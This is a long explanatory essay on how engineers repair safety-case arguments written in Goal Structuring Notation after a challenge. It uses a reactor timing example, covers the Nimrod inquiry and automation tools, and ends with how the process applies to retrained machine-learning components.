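    - **Goal:** Engineers have determined the delay in input and output.
  - **Test goal:** The worst measured time is 2.4 seconds.
  - **Loop goal:** The program detects excessive or infinite loops.

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. A timing tool adds up how long the instructions take along each possible path and reports the longest time. If the tool is correct, the real response time can never exceed the reported time, but it may always be shorter, because the slowest path might need a combination of inputs that cannot occur. Testing can underestimate the longest response time. The testers know that the system took 2.4 seconds at least once, but a case they did not try may be slower.

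In step 1, someone discovers a flaw in the timing tool after the regulator has accepted the safety case. In step 2, engineers check the edges of the goal structure and mark the timing analysis results with a cross.

In step 3, the goal about the slowest path loses its evidence, which puts the analysis goal in doubt and potentially the response goal too. The engineers notice that the response goal has other support. The slowest response the testers measured was 2.4 seconds, against a limit of 5 seconds, and their measurements didn't rely on the analysis. An untested case would have to take more than twice as long as that for the system to miss its limit.

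At step 4, the engineers have four options. They could accept the damage, since the test goal still supports the response goal, but Kelly and McDermid warn that the remaining argument would be "weaker and more questionable". They could batch the repair with others, although Kelly and McDermid set no limit on how long the weaker argument can stay in place. They could prune the argument back to the response goal and start again, but this seems excessive when static analysis is a sound method and only one tool was faulty. Kelly and McDermid think the best option is probably to correct the tool and repeat the analysis.

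The engineers then put this repair through step 2 as a possible challenge. It does not necessarily damage anything else, but the search draws attention to the assumption that the instruction times are correct. The analysis depends on this assumption, so they have to make sure it still holds when they repeat the work.

In step 5, suppose the corrected tool gives 2.9 seconds. Working downwards, the engineers leave the response goal unchanged because 2.9 is less than 5. They change the figure in the analysis goal from 2.7 to 2.9. They keep the wording of the goal about the slowest path but update its solution to refer to the new results.

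The reactor and its trip system have not changed since the regulator accepted the safety case. The only difference is that the engineers now have a more accurate estimate of the trip system's worst-case response time. If the new figure is right, the reactor was running safely throughout, but for a time the safety case relied on a number that nobody had good reason to believe.

The process would be much harder to follow if the new result were, say, 5.3 seconds. The engineers would then have evidence against the response goal, rather than just less evidence for it. The test goal would still be true, but it could no longer support the response goal alone, as it did while the analysis was in doubt. The engineers might argue, perhaps correctly, that the tool had counted an impossible path. They would need to identify that path and show that it was impossible, because no number of faster test results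 would settle the matter.

Kelly and McDermid also label the 2.7 seconds inconsistently, as a response time in one diagram and a cycle time in another. The difference matters because a program that reads its sensors once per cycle could just miss a dangerous reading, wait almost a full cycle to see it and take another cycle to act. With a 2.7-second cycle, that could take up to 5.4 seconds, which is over the limit. The text always refers to response time, so the cycle time label is probably a slip, but a maintainer who found both in a real safety case would have to check which was right.

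### Safety margins

The reactor example works out well partly because the argument had more support than it needed. Kelly and McDermid recommend that authors plan for this extra support, through safety margins or diverse arguments.

A safety margin is the amount by which a supporting claim exceeds what the claim above it needs. In Kelly and McDermid's example, the upper claim is that the probability of a hazard is below 1 in a million per year, and a fault tree shows that it is below 1 in 10 million. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of almost ten and the upper claim would still be true. They compare the margin to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs damage to the lower claim before it reaches the upper one.

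If the upper claim allows a value *T* and the supporting estimate is *E*, the claim still holds when an error multiplies *E* by less than *T*/*E*. For the reactor's analysis goal, this ratio is 5/2.7, or about 1.85. If every instruction took 50% longer than the engineers assumed, the worst case would be about 4 seconds and the response goal would still be met, but if every instruction took twice as long, the worst case would be 5.4 seconds and the goal would fail.

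This protection depends on knowing how big the error could be. An engineer who learns that a component fails three times as often as expected can see that a tenfold margin covers the increase and stop tracing its effects. But when someone finds a flaw in a timing tool, nobody knows whether the answer is wrong by 1% or by a factor of ten until the tool has been corrected. Until then, the 2.3 seconds between the analysis result and the limit could not be relied on. Kelly and McDermid instead rely on the margin between the test result and the limit, because the challenge did not affect the tests.

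Repeated changes can also use up a margin. With a tenfold margin, the failure rate can double three times, to eight times its original value, but a fourth doubling exceeds the margin. Maintainers who check only whether the upper claim still holds may not notice how little margin is left. GSN has no symbol for the size of a margin, so a maintainer has to find it by comparing the numbers in two goals. Some claims cannot have a margin, such as a goal that a hazard cannot occur, because no weaker result would satisfy them.

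### Diverse arguments

A diverse argument supports a goal with several claims or items of evidence, each sufficient alone. If one fails, the others can still support the goal. Kelly and McDermid say that the parts should ideally rest on independent evidence. They suggest combining different forms of analysis and testing, relying on separate safety mechanisms in the design, or using estimates alongside operating data.

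The benefit of a second supporting argument depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If two arguments for a goal each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If half of each argument's errors instead come from a shared cause, such as a mistake in a specification that both relied on, that chance rises to about 5%, although the goal structure looks the same.

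The reactor's analysis and tests are less independent than they seem. Both rely on the design goal, which is that the design is simple enough for tests or code analysis to find the worst case readily. If the program is more complicated than its designers believe, testers may miss slow cases and analysts may misunderstand how the code behaves. A challenge to the design goal would therefore weaken both the analysis and the tests.

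Engineers also need to check whether each part is sufficient on its own. Kelly and McDermid illustrate a diverse argument with the goal that hazard H1 cannot occur. The goal rests on a formal analysis showing that the condition behind H1 cannot occur, and on extensive rig testing in which H1 never occurred. The formal analysis might be enough alone, but the tests cannot be. If engineers run 3,000 independent tests under realistic conditions and never see the hazard, they can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 1 in 1,000 per test. This supports the goal but does not show that the hazard is impossible. If the formal analysis failed, engineers would have to weaken the goal.

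A reader cannot tell from the GSN links whether an author intends the supporting claims as alternatives. In the control-system argument, the design has to deal with H1, H2 and H3, so losing any one of these claims damages the goal above. In the H1 example, either claim is supposed to be enough. Kelly and McDermid draw the same solid arrows in both. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group interprets sub-goals to mean that the goal is true if they are all true, but this does not specify what follows when only some of them are true. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025), of the University of York, gives a key to GSN in which the link means that other claims or evidence support a claim, again without stating whether all of them are necessary.

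The H1 example has a strategy between the goal and its support, worded "Argument based upon diverse forms of evidence", from which a human reader knows what to do. The reactor argument has no such strategy. Its response goal has four sub-goals, and the reader has to work out that analysis and testing are alternatives while the other two probably are not.

An engineer who treats alternative claims as jointly necessary does some unnecessary repair work. Treating jointly necessary claims as alternatives is a more serious mistake, because the engineer can leave a false claim in the safety case, believing that something else supports it.

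### Recording "no impact" decisions

When engineers decide that the reactor's test goal is undamaged, they rely on a judgement that the flawed tool had nothing to do with the tests. They should justify this kind of decision in a note on the goal structure.

A useful note for the test goal might read, "Not affected by the timing tool flaw, because the testers measured response times on the running system and did not use the tool." A later reader can check that reason and might find that the testers used the tool's report of the slowest path to choose their inputs. The flaw could then have led them to test the wrong inputs, and the true worst case could be slower than 2.4 seconds. If the note said only "no impact", or if there were no note, the reader would have to reconstruct the whole decision to find the mistake.

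The notes also help when a second challenge arrives. An engineer may have dismissed a small rise in a component's failure rate because the margin was large enough. If the rate rises again, the next engineer needs to know why, since that reason may no longer apply.

Kelly and McDermid say only that such notes "can be useful", but Hawkins wants anyone who feels that an argument is still strong enough despite a challenge to document their reasons and have someone review them. This matters because the engineer who decides that a claim is undamaged may also be the one who would have to repair it.

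### The confirmation-bias objection

Step 4 seems likely to encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes or hopes to show. Kelly and McDermid describe repair as a way to "bring the safety argument back to the original state of supporting the claims", and all three of their questions ask how the argument can still hold. The engineer therefore begins with a conclusion and looks for a way to support it.

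Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. Her main paper is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She repeated the argument in a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She wrote that confirmation bias leads to incorrect safety cases, that most of the published ones she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience because a company that has to follow a set process cannot choose which information to give the regulator.

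Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Leveson objects to safety cases in general, but the objection is arguably stronger for repairs. When engineers write a safety case early in a project, they can still change the design cheaply if the argument does not work. Hawkins notes that producing a safety case after development has finished adds to the pressure to show that the system is safe. Repairs nearly always happen after development, when people already depend on the system and the organisation has told a regulator that it is safe.

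### The Nimrod safety case

Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers.

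The safety case took almost four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. According to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books in *Normalisation of Deviance*, it failed mainly because the people involved widely assumed that 30 years of successful flying meant the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers had written the safety case without involving the people who operated and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. Forty per cent of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230. He also warned that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the author writes the top goal first and then looks for support. His description confuses GSN with fault tree analysis,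 but the worry makes sense for GSN too. He had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

The Nimrod is good evidence that an organisation can spend years on a safety case while assuming its conclusion. It is weaker evidence about Kelly and McDermid's process, because the manufacturers were writing a new safety case for an old aircraft and had no damaged argument to repair. The closest parallel came long before the safety case. Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s did not alarm people, who came to accept them as normal. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, this was a series of "no impact" decisions with no written reasons.

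People also disagree about the review's findings on the cause of the accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. But the review also concluded, in a passage that Hawkins quotes, that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper care. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases. In his 2017 speech he called them invaluable, and he proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety.

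### Replies to the objection

Leveson's preferred alternative may not avoid the problem. Wilkinson pointed out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014) that prescriptive rules also rest on a claim, that a company will be safe if it follows them. In the 2014 discussion, Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who check designs for civil aircraft certification do not show the same bias, if the bias is such a big problem. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that some companies present the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems, and saw no sign of systematic bias in safety-case regimes. These impressions come from experienced people and could be right, but a bias that authors and reviewers share would be hard for either group to see.

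Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias is a real concern, but argued that a capable regulator must challenge the safety case rigorously, as he said regulators do offshore in Britain and Australia. He had worked on both regimes, so he knew them well but also had some interest in defending them. He criticised Leveson for relying so heavily on Nimrod, which he considered a seriously flawed example. He also quoted a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety-case rules had improved how offshore companies identify and control hazards. But he agreed with Leveson that there were few rigorous studies, which he attributed partly to the rarity of major accidents.

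An outside regulator doesn't share the company's reasons for wanting to keep the claim. This only partly answers Leveson's point about reviewers, who read an argument arranged to lead them to its conclusion. A reviewer may find it easier to spot a weak step in the argument than to think of a hazard that is missing from it.

Hawkins tries to change how people first write the argument. Authors look for challenges to each level of the argument as they write it, record them on the diagram and decide how to respond. Someone independent then reviews the result. His example is an insulin infusion pump. The authors begin with the goal that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which he says they should test, not assume. They then notice that their list of hazards omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard revealed by experience with earlier pumps. They add it to the list and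 add a new goal to the argument, which needs its own evidence. He recommends keeping a record of the challenges even after the authors have answered them, so that later readers can see what they considered.

This would help with repairs too, since the engineer would have to write down the case for and against the original claim. The weakness is that the authors still decide which challenges are significant enough to include. For example, they dismiss the possibility of someone modifying the pump after it leaves the factory, partly because the development team sees no credible way to do so. Hawkins leaves testing the method on larger examples, with independent authors, to future work.

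John McDermid and Tim Kelly also came to favour a less absolute conclusion. Haddon-Cave reported, and shared, their view that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and should show where more work is needed. With a top goal like this, engineers can report a problem without appearing to abandon the whole case.

The most practical safeguard for a repair like the reactor's is probably to decide what would count as failure before doing the new analysis. The engineers could write down that a result of 5 seconds or more from the corrected tool will challenge the response goal. They could also ask someone outside the team to judge any later argument that the tool was too pessimistic. Hawkins notes that an operator may need to restrict or even halt a system while engineers assess a challenge. If the result were 5.3 seconds, the reactor would stay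 shut down or run under tighter limits until someone showed that the slow path could not occur.

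## 2000–2021: Attempts to automate the process and what they showed

An engineer can follow the five steps on paper, but Kelly and McDermid found software support vital for anything beyond a trivial example. They wrote such software themselves, and over the next twenty years other researchers tried to automate individual steps. Most of these attempts rely on information that a goal structure lacks, which someone has to supply and keep accurate.

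### SAM and its authors' two limits

Kelly and McDermid built their process into version 4 of the Safety Argument Manager (SAM), a program for working with goal structures. The engineer marks an element as damaged, SAM applies the propagation rules to show where the damage might spread, and the engineer chooses which paths it follows. Kelly and McDermid insisted that a tool could not assess the impact of a change mechanically, and should instead be pessimistic, prompting the engineer to consider every potential effect.

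Their only explanation for this is that the assessment is an interactive process. The failure-analysis chain suggests a better reason, that a program working from the goal structure alone cannot determine where the damage stops.

Even a perfect implementation of the rules would not remove the two limits that Kelly and McDermid acknowledged: the goal structure may not match the safety case document, and links between pieces of evidence may be missing. For example, SAM would have no link to follow between the two fault trees that share a power supply's failure rate.

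### Step 1: Watching assumptions while the system runs

SAM is used only after someone has noticed a challenge. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed safety cases that help people notice challenges, and motivated the idea with an aviation example. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, which builds on their proposal, describes the aim as checking at run time whether the safety assumptions made during design are still valid.

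This could work, for example, with the train drivers who learn to cancel a warning buzzer by instinct. Suppose the safety case contains the assumption that drivers brake after the buzzer sounds. The operator could log each buzzer and each use of the brakes, and set a limit in advance, such as drivers braking within ten seconds at least 98% of the time. If the figure fell to 90%, the software would raise a challenge to the assumption, perhaps years before an accident.

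This requires someone to have written down the assumption, realised it might fail and chosen to measure braking. Monitoring therefore moves much of the difficulty of step 1 to the design stage, when engineers have more time to think but less experience of how people use the system.

*Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the field by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), found that the proposal included a way to assess how a change affects confidence in the argument, but no implementation details or tool. The review also found that the run-time approaches in general dealt only with changes to certain settings of the running system, not with changed hazards or requirements.

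Progress since then seems to have been slow. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk to a software certification group, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) still listed updating the argument as current work. They also described the traditional view that if an argument needs updating after the system enters service, it was invalid to begin with, which may discourage updates. That view is true of the reactor example, where the timing analysis had always been faulty, but much less so of a safety case that needs updating because drivers have changed their habits.

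### Step 2: Recording what each piece of evidence came from

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, addressed the missing links between pieces of evidence. They proposed adding a version number to every design document that a goal or context element mentions. Each solution would record its own version number, the inputs engineers used to produce it (with their versions), the stage of development it came from, and any clause in a safety standard that requires it.

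A program can then search for outdated evidence. If a solution's list includes version 1.0 of a document and the argument elsewhere refers to version 1.1, the program flags the solution. It can also flag an argument that cites two versions of the same evidence. If the inputs have input lists of their own, the program can also trace indirect dependencies, such as from a fault tree back through a failure analysis to the life tests on a single component.

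Their example is a system that estimates how much fuel is left in a heavy road vehicle. Running out is dangerous because the engine also powers the steering and brakes. The software has five threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor, and engineers had used a mathematical analysis to show that the threads could never get stuck waiting for one another. Suppose someone simplifies the design by moving one thread's work into another. The engineer updates the claims about what those threads do but forgets the analysis, which seems to concern something else. The program flags the analysis because it was based on an older version of the design.

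The power-supply problem would be just as easy to solve. Both fault trees would list version 1 of the failure data, so when someone issued version 2, the program would flag both trees.

A version number shows only that something has changed, so the program would flag the same evidence whether someone corrected a spelling mistake in the design document or redesigned the software. The program also depends on someone issuing a new version, so it flags nothing if service records show more failures but nobody updates the data file. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate wrote that they had not yet implemented the checks or studied whether they were feasible or useful.

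### Step 3: Calculating where the damage stops

In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat addressed the problem that kept an engineer in charge of SAM. Their method takes information about where damage stops from the fault tree and attaches it to the argument.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much an input can change before a conclusion changes. For a component with failure probability *B*, the measure is Δ*B*/*B*, where Δ*B* is the smallest increase in *B* that would make the system miss its target. A small ratio means the target is sensitive to that component.

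Suppose a hazard occurs only if two independent failures, A and B, both happen. Each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the probability of the hazard is 1 in a million. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the probability of either failure can rise tenfold to 1 in 100 before the hazard exceeds the limit, if the other stays the same. The increase is nine times the original value, so Δ*B*/*B* is 9 for both failures.

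Adding a failure C that causes the hazard on its own, with a probability of 1 in 200,000, brings the total to about 6 in a million, against a limit of 10 in a million. C can rise only from 5 to 9 in a million, so its Δ*B*/*B* is 0.8. A or B can now rise only fivefold, which gives a value of 4. C therefore ranks first in the analysis, although an engineer who looked only at the probabilities might worry most about A and B because each is 200 times as likely as C.

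Jaradat and colleagues then discuss the ranking with the system's developers, who choose the failures most likely to change. Each one gets at least one "safety contract", a short record attached to a goal in the argument. The contract guarantees a probability for some event in the tree as long as four assumptions hold:

- Only the named failure becomes more likely.
- Its probability rises by no more than a stated amount.
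- It remains independent of the other failures.
- The logic of the fault tree stays the same.

If a change stays within the contract, the engineer only needs to update the probability. If it breaks the contract, the engineer follows the contract's reference to the affected part of the argument. The contract records a safety margin, which GSN has no symbol for, and settles part of the question that Kelly and McDermid left to judgement.

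The first and third assumptions matter a lot. In the example without C, if A and B both become five times as likely, each is within its tenfold allowance, but the hazard's probability rises 25-fold to 2.5 in 100,000, well over the limit. Software that checked each allowance separately would report no problem. Even if only A rises fivefold, B's allowance falls from tenfold to twofold, so someone has to recalculate B's contract although nothing about B has changed.

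The calculation is even more sensitive to the assumption that the components fail independently. Suppose 2% of each component's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood that disables both. That cause alone has a probability of 2 in 100,000, twice the limit. Neither component fails more often than the engineers estimated, so the increase that the contract allows is still unused.

The method also needs a failure probability for each event. Jaradat and colleagues acknowledge that software changes are especially hard to predict, and Cârlan and colleagues conclude that the analysis works only for hardware. Jaradat and colleagues illustrate the method on a hypothetical aircraft braking system, so the example does not show how well it works with a real system's fault trees, which may be incomplete or out of date.

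Jaradat's doctoral thesis, *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2018), also used contracts for step 1. The contract sets a threshold for a safety requirement, and software compares data from the system in service with that threshold. This could reduce false alarms as well as detect challenges, since a component that fails at three times the expected rate needs no investigation if the contract allows up to ten times. Jaradat described his findings as preliminary.

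### Step 3 again: Reducing false alarms

Pessimistic rules add to the time engineers spend assessing changes. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) cites a study suggesting that engineers already spend an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on this work. According to the study, engineers found it harder to trace the effects of changes on requirements, specifications and test cases than on source code.

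Kokaly and colleagues designed an algorithm that compares the old and new versions of a system's design models and follows links from the changed parts to the safety case. It marks each element of the argument in one of three ways. "Revise" means the wording may need to change, for example because a goal mentions a component that no longer exists. "Recheck" means the wording can stay but the claim may no longer be true. "Reuse" means the change does not affect the element.

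The new algorithm resolves the ambiguity of "change" in the 1999 rules. An element marked "revise" passes a "recheck" mark to its immediate neighbours above and below, and that mark then spreads only upwards. In the level-crossing argument, the wrong test log would affect only the two goals above it.

Kokaly and colleagues also leave out the rule that passes a challenge from a goal to its own context. This removes some pointless work, but an engineer investigating late barriers would no longer be prompted to check whether trains were going faster than the speed assumed in the argument.

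They describe the algorithm as sound, meaning it never misses an affected element, but it flags too many elements. They suggest six ways to make it more precise, each of which needs extra information.

| Information that someone adds | Work that the engineer can then avoid |
|---|---|
| Links from each name in a goal to a part of the system | Revising the whole goal when only one named part has changed |
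| Which kinds of change each link is sensitive to | Revising a goal about an open door when the door gains a new "stuck" state |
| Whether a strategy needs all its sub-goals or only one | Rechecking a goal that another sub-goal still supports |
| Which changes cannot affect whether a goal is true | Rechecking a goal after someone renames a component |
| Which changes make evidence stronger | Rechecking a claim of 90% accuracy when new tests show 100% |
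| The safety standard's rules on integrity levels | Rechecking a goal when only its required level has changed |

With information about strategies, the software would identify which arguments are diverse, which GSN's arrows do not show. In the reactor example, it would detect that the test goal alone could support the response goal. It would then leave the response goal unmarked, even though losing the analysis weakens the argument. Kokaly and colleagues recognise this problem and leave the assessment of confidence to future work.

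The "stuck" door shows how easily someone could enter the wrong information. The new state need not affect a claim that the car warns the driver when the door "is open" at speed, but it matters if the wording is "is not closed", because a stuck door may not be closed. An expert who filled in the table carelessly would turn off an alert that the engineer needed, and the mistake would affect every later change of the same kind. Kokaly and colleagues say that the algorithm remains sound only if these entries are correct.

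Kokaly and colleagues test the first improvement on a car's powered sliding door. The door must not open or close above 15 km/h, so a control unit checks the speed before powering the motor, and a separate switch cuts the power above that speed as a backup. The engineers remove the switch. The basic algorithm marks eight elements for revision and four for rechecking, which they count as 48 units of work. With links for each name, the total falls to 28, about 42% less.

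The algorithm marks the same twelve elements in both cases. The saving comes from the measure of work, which counts two units for revising a claim and two more for each name in it that needs revision. Without counting names, the total would be 20 units either way. Knowing which word has changed probably does save an engineer some time, but the study did not time anyone doing the work.

The door example also shows why the number of flags a tool removes is not enough to judge it by. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 grades requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. This hazard needed level C, which the designers had split into level B for the control unit and level A for the switch. Without the switch, the control unit has to meet level C alone and needs stronger testing. The claim about the control unit is worded as before, but its required level has changed. The basic algorithm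 flags the claim for rechecking, while the improvement based on integrity levels would show the engineer the change in level.

Kokaly and colleagues still wanted to test the improvements on a large industrial example and to handle new components, which may need claims that the safety case does not yet contain. A hazard missing from the hazard list raises the same difficulty, because software cannot mark a claim that nobody has written.

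### Recording the dispute in GSN version 3

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group published version 3 of the GSN standard in May 2021. Unlike the tools described so far, which look for damage, the standard improves how people record it. Its dialectic extension includes the dashed challenge arrows and the crosses for defeated elements.

Unlike the single cross of 1999, the working group's extension distinguishes between unresolved challenges, successful challenges and challenges that have themselves been challenged. An unresolved challenge corresponds roughly to potential impact, and a cross to actual impact.

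The extension could turn the reactor team's "no impact" note into an argument that others can inspect. A reviewer who thought the flaw in the timing tool might have affected the tests could draw the counter-claim, "The testers used the flawed tool to choose their inputs." The arrow should point to the link between the test goal and the response goal, because the testers did measure 2.4 seconds and the doubt is whether that figure is good evidence about the slowest case. If the test records show that the testers chose their inputs without the tool, the engineers can add this evidence and cross out the counter-claim, leaving both visible to later readers.

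Version 3 also lets authors attach a separate argument about confidence to a link or a solution. An engineer could use this to record that the response goal still holds but has less support than before.

However, the extension does little to automate step 3. The working group's summary of the changes defines symbols for defeated elements and links but gives no rule for how a defeat affects the goals above it. *Dialectic Extension* documents software in which the diagram's author marks each defeated element by hand.

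### The 2021 literature review

Cârlan and colleagues believed theirs was the first systematic review of safety case maintenance. They looked for peer-reviewed research in English from 2000 to 2020. They started with papers that they and an earlier survey of safety case tools had identified, then searched the proceedings of ten conferences by hand, ran a keyword search of six databases and followed up related publications. One author ran the searches, another reviewed the selection and the third checked the extracted data.

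They selected 65 papers describing 26 approaches, although the counts for the stages add up to only 50. They compared the approaches by whether each one finds directly challenged elements, traces indirect damage, avoids false alarms, measures the impact in numbers, gives guidance on updating the argument and has a tool.

Of the 26 approaches, 15 found only the directly challenged elements, so they automated step 2 of Kelly and McDermid's process but none of the later steps. Another three avoided impact analysis by regenerating the affected part of the argument from templates. The remaining eight traced the impact of a challenge through the argument, and five of these could produce false alarms.

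Only two approaches, dynamic safety cases and the sensitivity analysis of fault trees, measured impact in numbers. According to the review's text, nine approaches gave no guidance on updating the safety case, but its table shows ten.

The approaches gave little guidance. Seven told engineers to verify the system again after certain changes, but none of these explained what to do if the new results were bad. In the reactor example, engineers would be told to repeat the timing analysis, but not what to do if the result was 5.3 seconds. Other approaches identified new parts of a system and suggested new claims about them, and the run-time approaches switched to a different safety case when the system changed its configuration.

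Cârlan and colleagues also found no approach that handled changes to contextual assumptions, although they credit AMASS, a European platform, with some support for updating a component's contracts when its assumptions change. That support covers only a small part of the problem, so an engineer still has to check by hand the whole argument that depends on a changed assumption. This is a serious gap because challenges to context spread furthest through the argument.

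SAM is one of only two approaches in the comparison that trace damage, offer guidance on updating and have a tool. The other is Checkable Safety Cases, from 2020, which the review also rates as free of false alarms. Two of the three reviewers, Cârlan and Gallina, helped to create Checkable Safety Cases, so that rating deserves some caution. The reviewers also warn that they may have misread approaches with few published details.

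None of the approaches met all six criteria, and Cârlan and colleagues reported that safety engineers in industry were still maintaining safety cases by hand. ISO 26262 and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, called for an impact analysis followed by an update but recommended no concrete technique for either. Kelly and McDermid had made a similar complaint about the standards of the 1990s.

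The review suggests that computers help most when a change is a new version of a document or model that someone has already linked to the argument. They help much less with noticing changes in the world, and hardly at all with choosing a repair. This fits Kelly and McDermid's decision to keep an engineer involved. But some of the difference may reflect what researchers chose to work on, since a tool that finds outdated files is easier to build and publish than one that advises a company to weaken a safety requirement.

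### Whether anyone has tested the process

Cârlan and colleagues took several of their criteria from Kelly and McDermid, including the distinction between direct and indirect impact, so their review measured how fully each tool implements those ideas. They did not test whether engineers who use a tool miss fewer damaged claims, and the review therefore cannot show whether the process works.

The papers that proposed the main methods do not answer this either. Kelly and McDermid relied on worked examples and their own experience with SAM. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not yet built their checks, and Kokaly and colleagues calculated a saving for one technique on one car door. None of them reports a controlled trial, though the review did not search specifically for trials, so one may exist elsewhere. Habli and colleagues note that supporters have justified safety cases in general with theory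 and "plausible, common-sense arguments", and people justify this process in similar ways.

A trial would not need to be very large. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same safety case and the same change. One group would use the process, and the other would review the document in the usual way. The researchers would need to plant the damage themselves, because nobody has a complete list of the damaged claims in a real safety case to check the answers against. They could then count the damaged claims each group missed, the undamaged ones it investigated and the hours it spent.

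They should also measure how often engineers within a group agreed, because Kelly and McDermid's original complaint was that two engineers could examine the same change and reach different conclusions. If engineers who used the process disagreed as often as the others, the process would have failed at one of its main purposes, even if it saved them time.

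## 2022 onwards: Applying the process to retrained machine-learning components

The maintenance tools of 2000 to 2021 worked best when someone had linked a claim to the part of the system it described. Engineers cannot make many of these links for trained models in vehicles and robots. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, wrote that developers cannot link a safety requirement to a specific part of a learned component.

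Terrosi et al. (2022), in *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors*, described a conflict between how safety engineers and machine-learning developers work. Safety engineers want a system to change as little as possible, with a clear record of every change. Machine-learning developers accept frequent changes and have no record of what retraining changed that would directly help verify the new model.

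### AMLAS and the effect of retraining

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by researchers at the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for writing safety cases for learned components. It includes GSN patterns for the argument.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that recognises pedestrians for a car's automatic emergency brake. The top goal is that the component meets the wider system's safety requirements for it within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. Context elements beside this goal refer to descriptions of the system, the domain and the component. Below the goal, one branch covers development and another covers deployment.

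If the developers add photographs to the training data and retrain the recogniser for the same roads, every claim in the goal structure could keep its wording, but much of the evidence would describe the old model. The table gives a reasonable interpretation of what would still be valid.

| AMLAS stage | What the evidence concerns | After retraining with extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | The requirements that the system places on the component | Still holds |
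| Requirements | How well the model has to perform | Still holds |
| Data management | Whether the data are suitable | Holds for the old photographs, but the new ones need checking |
| Model learning | How the developers trained the model | Needs updating |
| Model verification | How the model performs in tests | Needs repeating |
| Model deployment | How the model behaves inside the car | Needs repeating |

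The result depends on whether the component description gives the model's version number. If it does, retraining changes the description too. The description is context for the top goal, so the 1999 rules would then flag the entire argument.

### Cheng and colleagues: Evidence as formulas

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) mainly covers changes around a learned component. Its example is an automated guided vehicle, a driverless factory cart that uses a camera-based model for emergency braking. A cart that is safe in one factory may be unsafe at a higher speed or in another factory with narrower corridors.

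They try to turn each item of evidence and each assumption into a measurement or a logical formula, so that software can work out whether it is still true. For instance, a safety case might claim that the model's false alarms affect only the cart's performance and not its safety. This is true only if nothing hits the cart from behind when it brakes for no reason. Their formula covers every moment *t*, and in words it reads:

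*If the gap to the vehicle behind is at least B, the model reports an object that does not exist, and the cart's combined sensors also show one close ahead, then the gap stays above zero from t to t + T.*

Here *B* is the longest braking distance of the vehicle behind, and *T* is the longest time the cart needs to stop.

Each term in the formula has tags, such as "rear agent" and "braking distance". If a factory introduces faster forklifts, an engineer can search for these tags to find every item of evidence that might be affected. A forklift that slows by 1 m/s each second needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s and 4.5 metres from 3 m/s. A rule that forklifts stay 3 metres behind the cart would therefore satisfy the formula's condition at the old speed of 2 m/s but not at the new speed of 3 m/s.

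The search covers step 2 of Kelly and McDermid's process and part of step 3. Sometimes the software can also prove that a change is harmless, which supports a "no impact" decision. For example, if the camera takes more pictures per second, the formulas show that the cart can only travel a shorter distance before it stops.

A precise formula can still be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues note that they simplified theirs substantially. Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and stops within a second, after half a metre. A forklift 4.5 metres behind is moving at 3 m/s, and its driver takes half a second to react. The forklift needs 6 metres to stop and has only 5, so it hits the cart. But the formula covers only the first second, after which the gap is still about 2.1 metres, so it classifies the situation as safe. Engineers could fix this by including reaction time in the braking distance, but the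 software could not detect that it was missing.

For steps 4 and 5, Cheng and colleagues grade repairs by difficulty. If all the evidence still holds, an engineer only has to update the parameters stored in the safety case. Cheng and colleagues still suggest repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence fails, the team can try to restore it within the same argument, for example by collecting more data. In the hardest cases, the argument no longer fits and has to be restructured. This could happen if developers replaced a model that detects objects with one that labels every pixel of an image, because the new model would fail in different ways.

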